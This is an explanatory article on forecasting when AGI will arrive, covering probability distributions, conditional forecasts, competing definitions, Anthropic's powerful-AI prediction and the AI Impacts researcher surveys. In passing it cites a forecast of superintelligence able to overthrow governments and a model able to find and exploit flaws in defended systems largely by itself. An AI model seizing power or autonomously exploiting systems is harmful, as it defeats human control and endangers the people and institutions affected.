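# Forecasting when AGI will arrive, and communicating uncertainty about it

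## What a forecast of AGI says

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means AI that matches or exceeds people across most or all cognitive tasks, though writers differ on the exact threshold. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), from the policy research organisation RAND, defines AGI as a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can.

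The date matters for plans that take years to carry out. A government that expects AGI in three years has to settle its security rules and contingency plans now, while one that expects it in thirty can watch the labour market and respond. Sarma and colleagues point to wargames in 2024 in which the players' policy advice changed dramatically with their definition of AGI and the lead time they believed they had. Investors and AI companies face the same problem when they commit capital and plan research, as do individuals, on a smaller scale, when they consider a doctorate or a change of career. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, estimates that even a book takes about five years from plan to real impact.

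Forecasts from 2026 are a long way from agreement:

- Early 2026: users of Metaculus, a public forecasting site, had a median of about 2033, according to Sarma and colleagues.
- April–May 2026: the median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) gave 2050, provided that AGI comes before 2100 at all.
- 10 November 2026: Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, gave a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work arrives before 2028, if nobody deliberately slows development.
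- 27 November 2026: Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, had a median of 2040 for full automation, as Patel (2026) reported in *AI researchers debate what we should do next*.

Dates like these can make forecasters seem to disagree more than they do. Patel, a podcaster, brought Erdil together with Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) in 2027, for what Patel thought would be a debate. He asked them how likely it is that AI will accelerate AI research and produce systems more competent than any human expert before 2029. Erdil said about 20% and Kokotajlo more than 50%, and the two agreed that this was not a huge difference. The gap between 2027 and 2040 exists partly because the dates refer to different events and partly because each reduces a wide range of possible years to one.

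### A timeline is a distribution

A timeline, as people in the field use the term, is a probability distribution. The forecaster divides 100% probability among the years in which AGI might arrive, and may assign some of it to the possibility that AGI never arrives.

An AGI forecast is usually drawn as either a density chart or a cumulative chart. On a density chart, the height of the curve at any date is the chance of arrival per year around that date, and the area under the curve between two dates is the chance that AGI arrives between them. A cumulative chart shows the chance that AGI has arrived *by* each date, so its curve can only rise or stay level. The same forecast looks quite different on the two charts. The peak stands out on a density curve, but on the cumulative curve it is only the steepest point.

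A forecaster can summarize the whole curve with a single year or a range. The mode is the most likely year, the one under the peak. The median is the year by which the chance of arrival reaches 50%. The mean is the average of the possible years, weighted by probability. An 80% interval runs from the year by which AGI has a 10% chance of arriving to the year by which it has a 90% chance, leaving a one-in-five chance that it doesn't arrive within the interval.

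The mode, median and mean of a symmetrical bell curve are the same, so it does not matter which one a newspaper quotes. But forecasts of when AGI will arrive are rarely symmetrical. AGI cannot arrive in the past but could arrive very late, so the curve usually rises quickly to a peak and then trails off over decades. The longer this tail, the further apart the three figures are.

### One forecast, five headlines

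A hypothetical forecaster might model the wait for AGI as a lognormal distribution with a median of 6 years and a sigma of 1.2. "Lognormal" means that the logarithm of the wait follows a bell curve, so the wait is as likely to be less than half the median as more than double it. With a sigma of 1.2, one standard deviation multiplies or divides the median by e^1.2, or about 3.3, which puts roughly two thirds of the probability between 1.8 and 20 years.

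The other figures follow from those two numbers:

- mode = 6 × e^(−1.2²) = 6 × e^(−1.44) ≈ 1.4 years
- mean = 6 × e^(1.2²/2) = 6 × e^(0.72) ≈ 12 years
- 80% interval = 6 × e^(±1.28 × 1.2) ≈ 1.3 to 28 years

The chance that AGI arrives by the mode depends only on sigma. For a sigma of 1.2, the chance is about 12%, which is the area of a standard bell curve more than 1.2 standard deviations below the centre.

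If the forecaster writes all this down on 1 January 2027, an editor has at least five headlines to choose from.

| Figure | Wait | Date | Chance of AGI by then | Possible headline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of 80% interval | 1.3 years | April 2028 | 10% | "AGI could be here by spring 2028" |
| Mode | 1.4 years | June 2028 | 12% | "2028 the likeliest year for AGI" |
| Median | 6 years | January 2033 | 50% | "Even odds of AGI by 2033" |
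| Mean | 12 years | Spring 2039 | 73% | "AGI twelve years off on average" |
| End of 80% interval | 28 years | End of 2054 | 90% | "AGI may not come until the 2050s" |

All five headlines are accurate. The second is probably the most misleading, because "likeliest year" sounds like "likely". In this example, 2028 is more likely than any other calendar year, but its probability is only about 11%, and the forecaster thinks it 88% likely that 2028 will pass without AGI. The mean misleads in the other direction, because nearly three of its twelve years come from the 3% chance that the wait exceeds sixty years. A forecaster who revises her view of the remote future can therefore change the mean a lot without changing her view of the next decade.

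The same thing happens to real forecasts. A Spanish-language news story, ViveUSA's *¿Cuándo la IA superará a los humanos?*, ran under a headline in which researchers predict the year when AI "will take control". The year was 2047, which in the underlying survey is only the date by which the chance of machines outperforming people at every task reaches 50%. The story itself adds that nobody is forecasting a takeover for that date. A title can also cause confusion when it gives the mode. Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025) later added a note to *AI 2027*, their scenario of rapid AI progress, explaining that 2027 had been their modal year and that their medians were later.

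The median year from a group of forecasters leaves out both each forecaster's own uncertainty and the disagreement between them. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) found in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* that, across all the questions the Forecasting Research Institute put to its expert panel, these two sources each accounted for about half of the variation.

### Forecasts with an "if" in them

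An unconditional forecast gives the chance of an event across all the ways the world might go, while a conditional forecast gives the chance assuming something else is true. The two are easy to confuse, and when people repeat a conditional forecast, the condition is usually the first detail they leave out.

The panel's date of 2050, for example, is conditional. The Forecasting Research Institute asked for the probability that, before 2100, more than half of the panellists will agree that AGI exists, and the median expert said 80%. It then asked when this would happen if it did. The answers had a median of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. The unconditional chance by 2050 is therefore about 0.8 × 0.5, or 40%. The unconditional chance reaches 50% when the conditional chance reaches 62.5%, which happens in the later 2050s if we interpolate linearly between the published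 points. This arithmetic is rough because it multiplies the medians of two separate sets of answers, but it gives a date more than five years after 2050. The institute's heading puts the median forecast at 2050, and the condition appears only in the text below it.

Other conditions concern what people will do. Lifland and colleagues assume no substantial deliberate slowdown. *On Dwarkesh Patel’s November 2026 Podcast With Paul Christiano* (thezvi, 2026) reports a forecast with a similar assumption from Christiano, an AI safety researcher, who gives a 1 in 3 chance, absent any slowing down, of superintelligence powerful enough to overthrow the government within a year. To make such a forecast unconditional, a reader has to estimate the probability of a slowdown and the chance of arrival if one occurs. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 50% chance by some date without a slowdown and 10% with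 one, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The unconditional chance is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 10%, or 34%. Somebody who expects governments to step in can therefore accept the 50% estimate and still think AGI probably won't arrive by that date.

The passage of time is also a condition. Suppose that six years go by and the invented forecaster's AGI has not arrived. She has to discard the half of her distribution that lay in those years and rescale the rest, and her new median falls about 13.5 years after the start, which is 7.5 years further on. Her date has receded although she has kept the same distribution throughout. (In practice she would also have six years of evidence about AI progress, which could push the date either way.)

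### Uncertainty about facts, models and words

A wide interval can have quite different causes, and they call for different remedies.

Some of the uncertainty is about facts. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, estimated in autumn 2026 that the AI company Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate. According to Lifland and colleagues, METR would not have been surprised by any figure from 1.3 to 3 times. The true value is somewhere in that range, and better data from inside the company would narrow it.

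Even forecasters who agree on the facts face uncertainty about the model, because they still have to choose a rule for turning those facts into a date. Lifland and colleagues tried several rules for what they call the superhuman AI researcher, roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on the best human researchers without AI. A straight-line extrapolation of AI systems' "research taste", their skill at judging which ideas to pursue, gave July or September 2027. An exponential extrapolation of how much staff say AI speeds them up gave mid-2028. The team's larger model, restricted to runs that fit METR's estimate of AI's current contribution, gave February 2027.

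The methods' estimates differ by less than a year and a half, but they could all be wrong together because the methods come from one team and are fitted to overlapping evidence.

The team's own record supports the objection. Less than three months earlier, even the most aggressive version of their model had given less than a 4% chance of an AI-driven acceleration as large as the one they now infer from METR's report. They list possible explanations for the miss but reach no strong conclusion. The earlier model's intervals covered uncertainty about its inputs but left out most of the chance that the model itself was wrong.

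Critics also dispute the choice of evidence. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that forecasts built on benchmark tasks greatly overstate what AI can do in practice. Naam cites internal data from OpenAI and Google, in which real work is messier than the benchmarks and the tasks that AI completes are far shorter.

A single revision to a forecast can reflect both new facts and a change to the model. In *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026), Kokotajlo moved his median forecast for an automated coder from late 2029 to mid-2028. An automated coder is an AI good enough that a leading company would rather lose all its human software engineers than give it up. New measurements account for part of the move, but Kokotajlo had also lowered the task length he thought such a system would need to handle at 80% reliability, from tasks that take a skilled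 person three years to tasks that take one year. Four months later, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) conceded in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that it is unclear which task length corresponds to an automated coder, or whether any finite length does.

Forecasts of AGI are also uncertain because people use words differently, and more data or modelling cannot remove that uncertainty. Zvi Mowshowitz's newsletter post *Quickly, There's No Time* lists events that people may have in mind when they talk about timelines, from the first system with some capability, through the point after which human decisions no longer change the outcome, to the death of everyone. Even a term that everyone agrees to use can be vague. Ord, in the Forethought essay, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers climbing into it cannot name the step at which they entered, though at some point they were plainly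 inside. He adds that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that current AI should count as AGI. Two people could agree on every fact about today's systems and still disagree about whether the forecast event has happened. The practical remedy is to specify in advance what will count as the event happening. Forecasters call these conditions resolution criteria.

### Calibration, and why one event cannot test it

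Calibration is how closely a forecaster's stated probabilities match how often the events happen. A forecaster who gives a 30% chance to each of a hundred events is well calibrated at 30% if about thirty of them happen, but not if sixty do. Checking calibration requires many forecasts, because any probability other than 0 or 100% is compatible with either outcome of a single event.

AGI, on any one definition, can arrive for the first time only once. Suppose one forecaster gave it a 10% chance by the end of 2030 and another gave it 60%, and it arrives in 2029. The arrival is evidence in favour of the second forecaster, by a ratio of six to one, but it cannot establish that events to which she gives 60% happen 60% of the time. Nor does it refute the first forecaster, who gave arrival by the end of 2030 a 10% chance. Similarly, in the lognormal example, an arrival after one year or after thirty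 would fall outside the 80% interval, but it would not refute the forecast, which puts a 20% chance on an arrival outside that interval.

The field has no resolved AGI forecasts to calibrate on, but a forecaster's record on nearer-term questions can be checked. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, scored several groups, himself included, against 18 months of AI progress and found that nearly all had predicted slower progress than occurred. These scores are useful, but twenty questions about AI over the same 18 months are not twenty independent tests, because one unexpected acceleration can make a forecaster wrong on most of them. Sarma and colleagues also point out that good calibration on short-term questions does not guarantee accuracy about an unprecedented event.

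## How the definition of AGI moves the date

In a 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median forecast was 2047 for "high-level machine intelligence" and 2116 for "full automation of labour". Metaculus has two questions about general AI, one harder than the other, and an undated copy of its question list shows medians of September 2027 and November 2030. The same pool of forecasters produced both dates in each pair, so the gap mostly reflects the difference between the events being forecast, not different views of how fast AI is improving.

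Definitions explain only some of the disagreement about timelines. Sarma and colleagues note that people with similar training, looking at the same data in the same organisations, often reach very different conclusions even when they agree on terms. But nobody can tell how large that remaining disagreement is until forecasters use the same definition of AGI.

### Capability, deployment and transformation

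Sarma and colleagues distinguish three stages that people conflate when they talk about AGI "arriving". A capability exists once the first system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment follows when widely used products and workflows incorporate the capability. Societal transformation begins when AI measurably affects productivity, labour markets, national security or geopolitics on a large scale.

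The stages can be far apart. Productivity gains across American manufacturing came two to four decades after the first factories installed electricity. AI researchers usually forecast capability, while economists usually forecast economic change, so a researcher who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 may both be right.

Adding the electrical lag to every AI forecast would be a mistake, though. Software spreads through data centres that already exist, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months of its launch. A sufficiently capable AI might also help deploy itself. But people who expect slow diffusion think sign-ups are the wrong measure, because opening an account is far easier than reorganising a hospital around a new tool.

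### The definitions side by side

The table below compares six events that forecasters have tried to date. The criteria for "weakly general AI" come from Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, an earlier version of the question. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* lists the first three criteria for the harder Metaculus question, and Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a prediction-market copy of that question, lists the fourth. LEAP is the Forecasting Research Institute's expert panel. The automated coder and TED-AI (top-human-expert-dominating AI) are milestones of the AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*. "Powerful AI" is Anthropic's term, and its description comes from an essay by the company's chief executive, Dario Amodei, as quoted in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting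 AGI by early 2027?*

| Event | What the AI has to do | What outsiders can check |
|---|---|---|
| Weakly general AI (Metaculus) | A single system passes a Turing test at the level of the Loebner Silver Prize; scores 90% on Winograd problems, which test common sense in language; reaches the 75th percentile on SAT mathematics; and explores all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* with under 100 hours of play | The scores and the game, but not what the developer used for training |
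| First general AI system (Metaculus) | A single system passes a two-hour adversarial Turing test with text, images and audio; assembles a 1:8 model Ferrari or an equivalent from instructions; averages 90% on a broad knowledge test; and gets 90% of the problems in the APPS coding benchmark right with its first answer | Almost everything, given a public demonstration |
| AGI (LEAP) | A commercial system outperforms the 90th-percentile professional of 2025 in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the economically useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour | Price and availability; performance only by sampling jobs and tasks |
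| Automated coder (AI Futures Project) | A leading laboratory would sooner lose all its human software engineers than stop using the AI for coding | Very little, because the choice is hypothetical |
| TED-AI (AI Futures Project) | The AI matches or exceeds the best human professionals at virtually all cognitive tasks, including learning new skills | Clear failures; success would need tests in nearly every field |
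| Powerful AI (Anthropic) | The AI is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, has every interface a remote worker has, works alone for hours, days or weeks, and can run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed | Interfaces and speed; "smarter than a Nobel Prize winner" has no agreed test |

The Metaculus questions are the easiest to settle and the furthest from what most people mean by AGI. A system could meet all four of the harder question's criteria and still be worse at accounting than a competent accountant. A system that could do every office job in the world would still fail if it couldn't assemble the model Ferrari. Sarma and colleagues argue that concrete criteria probably make the dates on forecasting sites too early, because narrow requirements are easier to meet. That seems right for exam scores, but a robotics requirement could just as easily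 make the date later.

Even these criteria leave room for argument. The earlier question allows fewer than ten SAT exams in the training data, a limit that outsiders usually can't verify. It also requires a "unified" system, to rule out four specialised programs joined together. A unified system can, for example, explain its reasoning on an exam problem. If people dispute the result, the question's author and two AI experts he chooses vote on it. The official date is the day somebody publicly describes the system, so it would be a year later if a company kept its AGI secret for a year.

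LEAP's definition is much closer to the economic question, which makes it harder to check. Nobody is going to test an AI against the 90th-percentile professional in every desk job, so LEAP uses the majority opinion of its panel instead. A majority is easy to count, but each panellist now has to forecast her colleagues' opinions as well as the technology. If she thinks they will be slow to agree that AGI has arrived, she should forecast a later date for the vote than for AGI itself.

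The institute has had trouble with this device before. *A major flaw in the Forecasting Research Institute's* (2025) objected to an earlier LEAP question about scenarios for 2030, which asked respondents to predict what percentage of the panel would hold a given view, on the grounds that the answers do not show how probable respondents think a scenario is. A comment under the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP* credits the institute with revising its report in response. The 2026 AGI question avoids that mistake by asking for a probability. It has a smaller problem, which is that a footnote to the published results describes the bar as beating "the top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and that is much harder than beating the 90th percentile.

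The definitions also refer to different stages of development. LEAP's AGI must be on sale at a tolerable price, so it has to be at or near deployment, while powerful AI and the automated coder can exist entirely inside one company. All else being equal, someone who expects a long gap between laboratory and market should forecast a later date for LEAP's AGI than for the other two.

### Making Anthropic's prediction testable

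In March 2025 Anthropic wrote that it expected powerful AI in late 2026 or early 2027. In a late 2025 essay, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research tried to make this prediction falsifiable, which took a surprising amount of work.

The author first had to decide what powerful AI would be able to automate, and inferred three things from Amodei's description:

- AI research and development, with virtually no human help, at a pace at least comparable to what human researchers would achieve.
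- The remote part of scientific research at almost any given company or laboratory, in most of the relevant fields.
- The vast majority of white-collar jobs that people can do remotely, with enough computing power to replace perhaps a quarter or more of that work in America.

The author generously read the deadline of "early 2027" as the first six months of the year, though it could mean the first four. If AI obviously can't do these things at the start of July 2027, the prediction has failed. Automation of AI research should be the easiest of the three to judge, at least for people who work at AI companies. The public may have to wait longer to find out, because the prediction doesn't require Anthropic to release the system.

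The prediction also had no clear probability. Anthropic wrote "we expect" in its blog post, but told the US government in a formal submission that such systems "could emerge as soon as late 2026 or 2027". Amodei was even less definite in his original essay, where he allowed that powerful AI might take much longer. The author settled on a probability of about 50%, so a miss alone would be only modest evidence against Anthropic's view of AI progress.

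Finally, the author wanted checkpoints before 2027, but Anthropic had supplied hardly any, so the author built a schedule from *AI 2027*, placing powerful AI halfway between that scenario's superhuman AI researcher and its superhuman remote worker. The scenario reaches that point in September 2027. In October 2025, real AI seemed about four months behind the scenario, and Anthropic's date for powerful AI was six months earlier than the scenario's, so 27 months of the scenario's progress had to fit into 17 months. On this compressed schedule, by March 2026 AI would usually succeed at engineering tasks that take a person a day. By June it would usually succeed at tasks that take two weeks, and by September at tasks that take many months. It would fully automate research engineering by December, three months before powerful AI.

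The author gave this about a 6% chance, mainly because of METR's trend in time horizons, the length of task that AI can complete at a given success rate. If the trend continued to the end of 2026, AI would complete benchmark tasks of about 16 hours at 50% reliability and three hours at 80%, which is far short of automating all research engineering.

Something would therefore have to break the trend. AI might do so by speeding up its own development, but the author estimated that making engineers ten times faster might make AI progress only about 70% faster. A large breakthrough might also break the trend, but the author thought breakthroughs of that size come about once a decade. Even after engineering was automated, the last few skills could be hard to develop, and powerful AI could take another one to four years.

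The author had more sympathy for a cruder argument. AI could barely do software engineering on its own 18 months earlier and was now decent at it, so perhaps another 18 months would be enough, whatever the trend lines showed. Partly for this reason, the author gave a 15% chance that AI would make engineers more than ten times as productive by the end of 2026.

The 6% now looks low in one respect, because progress has been faster than the essay's trend. According to the Forecasting Research Institute, on 8 May 2026 METR added a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model with an 80% time horizon of three hours and six minutes. The essay's trend did not reach that level until the end of the year. Anyone repeating the calculation today should assume faster progress. However, much of the reason for the 6% was the arguments about stubborn skills and the step after engineering, which don't depend on the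 trend. According to the essay, even if AI was on the compressed schedule in June 2026, the chance of powerful AI by early 2027 would rise only to about 15%.

The merit of this exercise is that critics can dispute nearly every number in it. A forecaster who says only "AGI 2027" gives them no task to test, no deadline within the year and no probability to score, and can claim success when the next impressive model comes out.

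### Claims that AGI has already arrived

Like the *Nature* piece that Ord cites, two technology executives claimed in 2026 that AGI was already here. Hindustan Times' *GPT-6 Astra* reported that when OpenAI launched the model on 3 September, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters "Welcome to the AGI era". He said he believed the model qualified as AGI. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* gives a fuller, more tentative remark, in which he guessed that people looking back in a couple of years would date the creation of AGI to "about this time" and perhaps to this model. Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, also said that AGI had arrived, but he offered no specific definition, according to Expansión's *La AGI ha llegado* (2026).

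OpenAI's position was less clear than Brockman's. The launch materials made no formal claim of AGI, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Days earlier, chief executive Sam Altman had reportedly called AGI "a very poorly defined term" and, at best, an irrelevant marketing term.

The most striking evidence that Astra is AGI came from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark that drops an AI into unfamiliar game-like environments without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two scores that differ because of the harness, the software that connects the model to the test. Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness, which carried forward only the notes it chose to keep, and 99.9% with one that also preserved its internal reasoning between moves. It used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.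 But ARC Prize itself rejected the conclusion that Astra is AGI, because the benchmark's puzzles are closed and follow fixed rules, unlike the real world.

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and longstanding critic of generative AI, replied that declaring AGI without first defining it confuses the debate. He also argued that Astra does not meet the conventional definitions, because strength in areas such as programming does not show general ability.

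OpenAI's Charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable ...". Astra scored 59.3% on a benchmark of realistic office tasks and 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests the automation of multi-step workflows. These scores don't suggest that Astra outperforms people at most work, but they can't settle the question because they don't compare Astra with human workers. The case for calling Astra AGI is much weaker under LEAP's definition, which has to be met in every desk occupation, and the harder Metaculus question also requires a robot.

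### Uneven abilities

A more basic objection is that AGI is the wrong thing to forecast. AI can be expert at coding and poor at elementary physical reasoning, a pattern researchers call a jagged frontier. On this view, if abilities stay this uneven, forecasters have no single quantity to track towards a threshold and no agreed way to combine the many that are rising.

One response to this objection is to combine them anyway. Sarma and colleagues describe a proposal by Hendrycks and others that divides human cognition into ten domains, tests AI in each and produces an overall AGI score. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 scored 57%. But an overall score can hide a missing ability. With equal weights, a system that scores 90% in nine domains and zero in long-term memory gets 81%, even though it still couldn't do many jobs.

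Sarma and colleagues give a better answer. They argue that the threshold is coherent if AGI means performing *all* tasks at the level of human experts. However uneven AI capabilities are, AGI arrives when the weakest of them reaches that level. Sarma and colleagues concede that progress short of that point is hard to interpret, because a system that outperforms people in 80% of domains may be very close to AGI or very far from it.

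The answer works for definitions that say "all" or "every", but Sarma and colleagues themselves define AGI by "most" economically valuable work. Suppose the economy consists of ten equally valuable lines of work, and AI overtakes people in two of them each year from 2026 to 2029, then in the last two only in 2045. AGI in the sense of "most work" arrives in 2028 and AGI in the sense of "all work" in 2045, so people who agree about every fact could date AGI 17 years apart. At the end of 2029, with eight of the ten done, an observer couldn't tell from the count alone whether the other two would take one year or sixteen.

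AGI can still be forecast when AI abilities are uneven, but the date then depends heavily on whether the definition uses "most" or "all", and a single date is a poor guide to what happens before then. Sarma and colleagues recommend tracking several capabilities separately. This is the better approach for security, because an AI can become dangerous in one field long before it is general in any sense. For example, OpenAI says Astra is its first model to cross the "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity in its safety framework, meaning that it can find unknown flaws in well-defended systems and exploit them largely by itself.

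## Asking researchers, forecasters and markets

The dates of 2047 and 2116 come from AI Impacts, a research project that Katja Grace leads. It surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024, and newspapers usually report a single year from each survey. Calculating that year from a few thousand questionnaires takes several steps, and some of the choices involved change the result by decades.

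### From questionnaire to headline

For its *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023), AI Impacts collected the names of researchers who had published at six leading AI venues in 2022, and found email addresses for 20,066 of them (92%). It first offered $50 to about a thousand randomly chosen researchers and nothing to another thousand, compared the response rates, and decided to pay everyone. About 1,600 of the emails bounced. Of the remaining 18,459 people, 2,778 (15%) answered at least one question.

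The response rate sounds low, and Sarma and colleagues warn that surveys like this may overrepresent researchers who are optimistic about their field. Grace answers in AI Impacts' *FAQ* that a survey with more than 20,000 invitations can expect a rate of about 10%. The invitation also described the topic only as "the future of AI progress", so people with strong views on AI risk had little reason to pick it out. She did find that researchers who took their first degree in Asia were less likely to respond and expected human-level AI sooner, so a representative sample would probably give a slightly earlier date. It is harder to know how many people deleted the email because they find the subject silly. Grace knows of a few people who refused because of their opinions, but thinks such refusals are too rare to matter much.

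AI Impacts then asks a random subset of respondents about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), which exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. It asks the rest about full automation of labour (FAOL), which is reached when machines could do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers. Both questions are about feasibility, so a job counts as automatable even if employers keep people in it.

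Half of the respondents see three probabilities (10%, 50% and 90%) and give a number of years for each. The other half see three periods (10, 20 and 40 years for HLMI) and give a probability for each. Either way, each respondent's answers give three points on a cumulative probability curve.

The team fits a gamma distribution, a family of curves that statisticians often use for waiting times, to each respondent's three points. It then averages the curves by taking, for each calendar year, the mean of all respondents' probabilities of arrival by that year. The headline date is the year in which this average reaches 50%, which may not be close to any answer the typical researcher gave.

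The curve-fitting matters least, although it looks like the most dubious step. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalysed the 2023 data and noted that a gamma curve has only two adjustable parameters, so it generally can't pass through three points. One respondent gave an event a 90% chance within 150 years, but the fitted curve's figure was 99.98%. When Adamczewski switched to curves that pass through every point, however, the overall results barely changed.

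### Four rounds of answers

*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first round, in which 352 respondents collectively gave HLMI a 50% chance of arriving within 45 years. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2025), by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, covers the 2022 and 2023 rounds. AI Impacts published the fourth round in September 2026 as *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. A Hungarian news story, Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), gives that round's dates.

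| Round | Respondents | 50% chance of HLMI | 50% chance of FAOL | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 2136 | 75 years |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 2164 | 104 years |
| 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 2116 | 69 years |
| 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 2098 | 56 years |

(Some accounts give 2059 for HLMI in 2022. That was the preliminary figure in AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022).)

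The HLMI date hardly moved for six years. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022), a separate team's survey of 296 researchers in 2019, also found a date of 2060. The date then moved 13 years earlier in just over a year, a period that included the launch of ChatGPT. AI Impacts had expanded its survey from two venues to six in the meantime, but that doesn't explain the change, because researchers from the four new venues held much the same opinions as those from the original two.

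The same researchers barely changed their forecasts for particular skills. Both rounds asked about 32 specific tasks, such as folding laundry and writing a best-selling novel. Grace and colleagues found that the expected dates came forward by one year on average, and that 11 of the 32 moved later. A year is a bigger change for a task expected in five years than for one expected in forty, but the small shift is still hard to reconcile with cutting the expected wait for AI that can do everything by a third. The researchers seem to have revised their general impression of AI far more than their expectations for specific tasks.

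AI Impacts collected the 2024 answers that December and published them 21 months later, so they predate nearly everything that happened in 2025 and 2026. The response rate had also fallen. The team sent 19,874 invitations and received 2,052 replies, of which 1,580 remained after it removed people it had invited by mistake. According to Portfolio, the survey team thinks researchers at the leading AI companies are probably underrepresented, because those companies now publish less at the venues from which the survey draws its sample.

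More recent polling is much weaker evidence. In October 2026 the website Cybernews questioned 103 researchers online, and Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 22% of them thought AGI already existed and another 24% expected it within two years. The poll defined AGI only as handling a wide range of intellectual tasks at the level of a well-trained person, which is far easier to achieve than HLMI. More than half the respondents also said that AGI would need a fundamental breakthrough, which is hard to reconcile with such short timelines.

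### Why 2047 and 2116 can come from one survey

In the 2023 survey, researchers put full automation of labour 69 years after HLMI, and the gap was wider in the 2022 survey. By the survey's own definitions, full automation should not come after HLMI. If machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, it is hard to see which occupation is left. Grace and colleagues write that they do not know why the researchers put it so much later.

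Different people answered the two questions, so no individual gave contradictory answers. But random assignment should have made the two groups alike, so the difference has to come from the questions. One possible cause is that only the HLMI question told respondents to assume that science continues "without major negative disruption". That assumption would make the HLMI forecasts earlier, but respondents would need a very gloomy view of the coming century for it to explain a 69-year gap.

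The questions asked beforehand are a more plausible explanation. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to estimate when the work of truck drivers, surgeons, shop assistants and AI researchers would be automated. They then had to think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. Someone who has just thought about such an occupation is likely to give a late date for all of them. The wording may also matter, because "task" suggests something that fits on a benchmark, while "occupation" suggests a whole person with clients, colleagues and legal responsibilities.

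Grace and colleagues also asked respondents how much of the distance to human-level performance their field had covered since they joined it. If progress continued at the same rate, the median time remaining would be 19 years, compared with 24 for the direct question about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 93 for full automation. This only mildly supports the HLMI date over the later one, because reaching human level in one specialty requires much less than automating everything.

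Forecasts also depend on the form in which respondents give their answers. In AI Impacts' 2023 survey, respondents who gave years for fixed probabilities reached a 50% chance of HLMI after 17 years, or roughly 2040, while those who gave probabilities for fixed years reached it after 34 years, or roughly 2057. AI Impacts combined both sets of answers to get its headline estimate of 2047.

The raw answers in Adamczewski's reanalysis are inconsistent. The median answer was 20 years when researchers were asked how long it would take to reach a 50% chance, but 30% when they were asked for the chance within 20 years. Perhaps people who see "10, 20 and 40 years" treat the list as a hint about what is reasonable and spread their probabilities over it. Whatever the cause, many researchers evidently form a probability distribution only when asked for one, and the way the question is asked affects their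 answer.

### Averaging people who disagree

Even with perfect questions, someone has to combine the answers. Suppose three researchers give AGI 80%, 20% and 5% chances of arriving by 2035. The mean is 35% and the median is 20%. Both are legitimate summaries, but a minister would probably react differently to "about one in three" than to "one in five".

If the most sceptical researcher lowers her estimate from 5% to 0.1%, going from "unlikely" to "practically impossible", the median stays at 20% and the mean falls only to about 33%. A third method, the geometric mean of odds, is much more sensitive to such changes. It converts each probability to odds, multiplies the odds together, takes the cube root (for three people) and converts the result back to a probability. It gives 27% for the original answers and 9% after the sceptic's revision. This large drop is right if she has good reason to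 be so confident, but badly wrong if she chose 0.1% only for emphasis.

Adamczewski could not use the geometric mean on the survey, because in nearly every year some respondents' fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0 or 1, and a single such answer forces the result to 0 or 1. Averaging the years doesn't work either, because a few respondents gave enormous numbers. The mean wait for a 50% chance of HLMI was 1,310 years, while the median was 20. That left him with the mean of the probabilities, which AI Impacts uses, and the median.

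He chose the median and pooled the HLMI and FAOL answers into one forecast. His table compares the result with AI Impacts' method:

| Method | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean, HLMI only | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| Mean, FAOL only | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Median, both pooled | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(His rerun of AI Impacts' method for FAOL gives 2110 where Grace and colleagues have 2116.)

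The last row pools the answers behind the first two rows, yet its 80% date is earlier than either of theirs because it uses medians instead of means. People who think the event is centuries away always pull the mean towards later dates, but they have little effect on the median once they are in the minority. The few who expect the event soon also have little effect on the median, which is why the last row's 20% date is so late compared with the HLMI row's. Taking medians therefore narrows the forecast and makes the researchers as a group look surer than they do under the mean.

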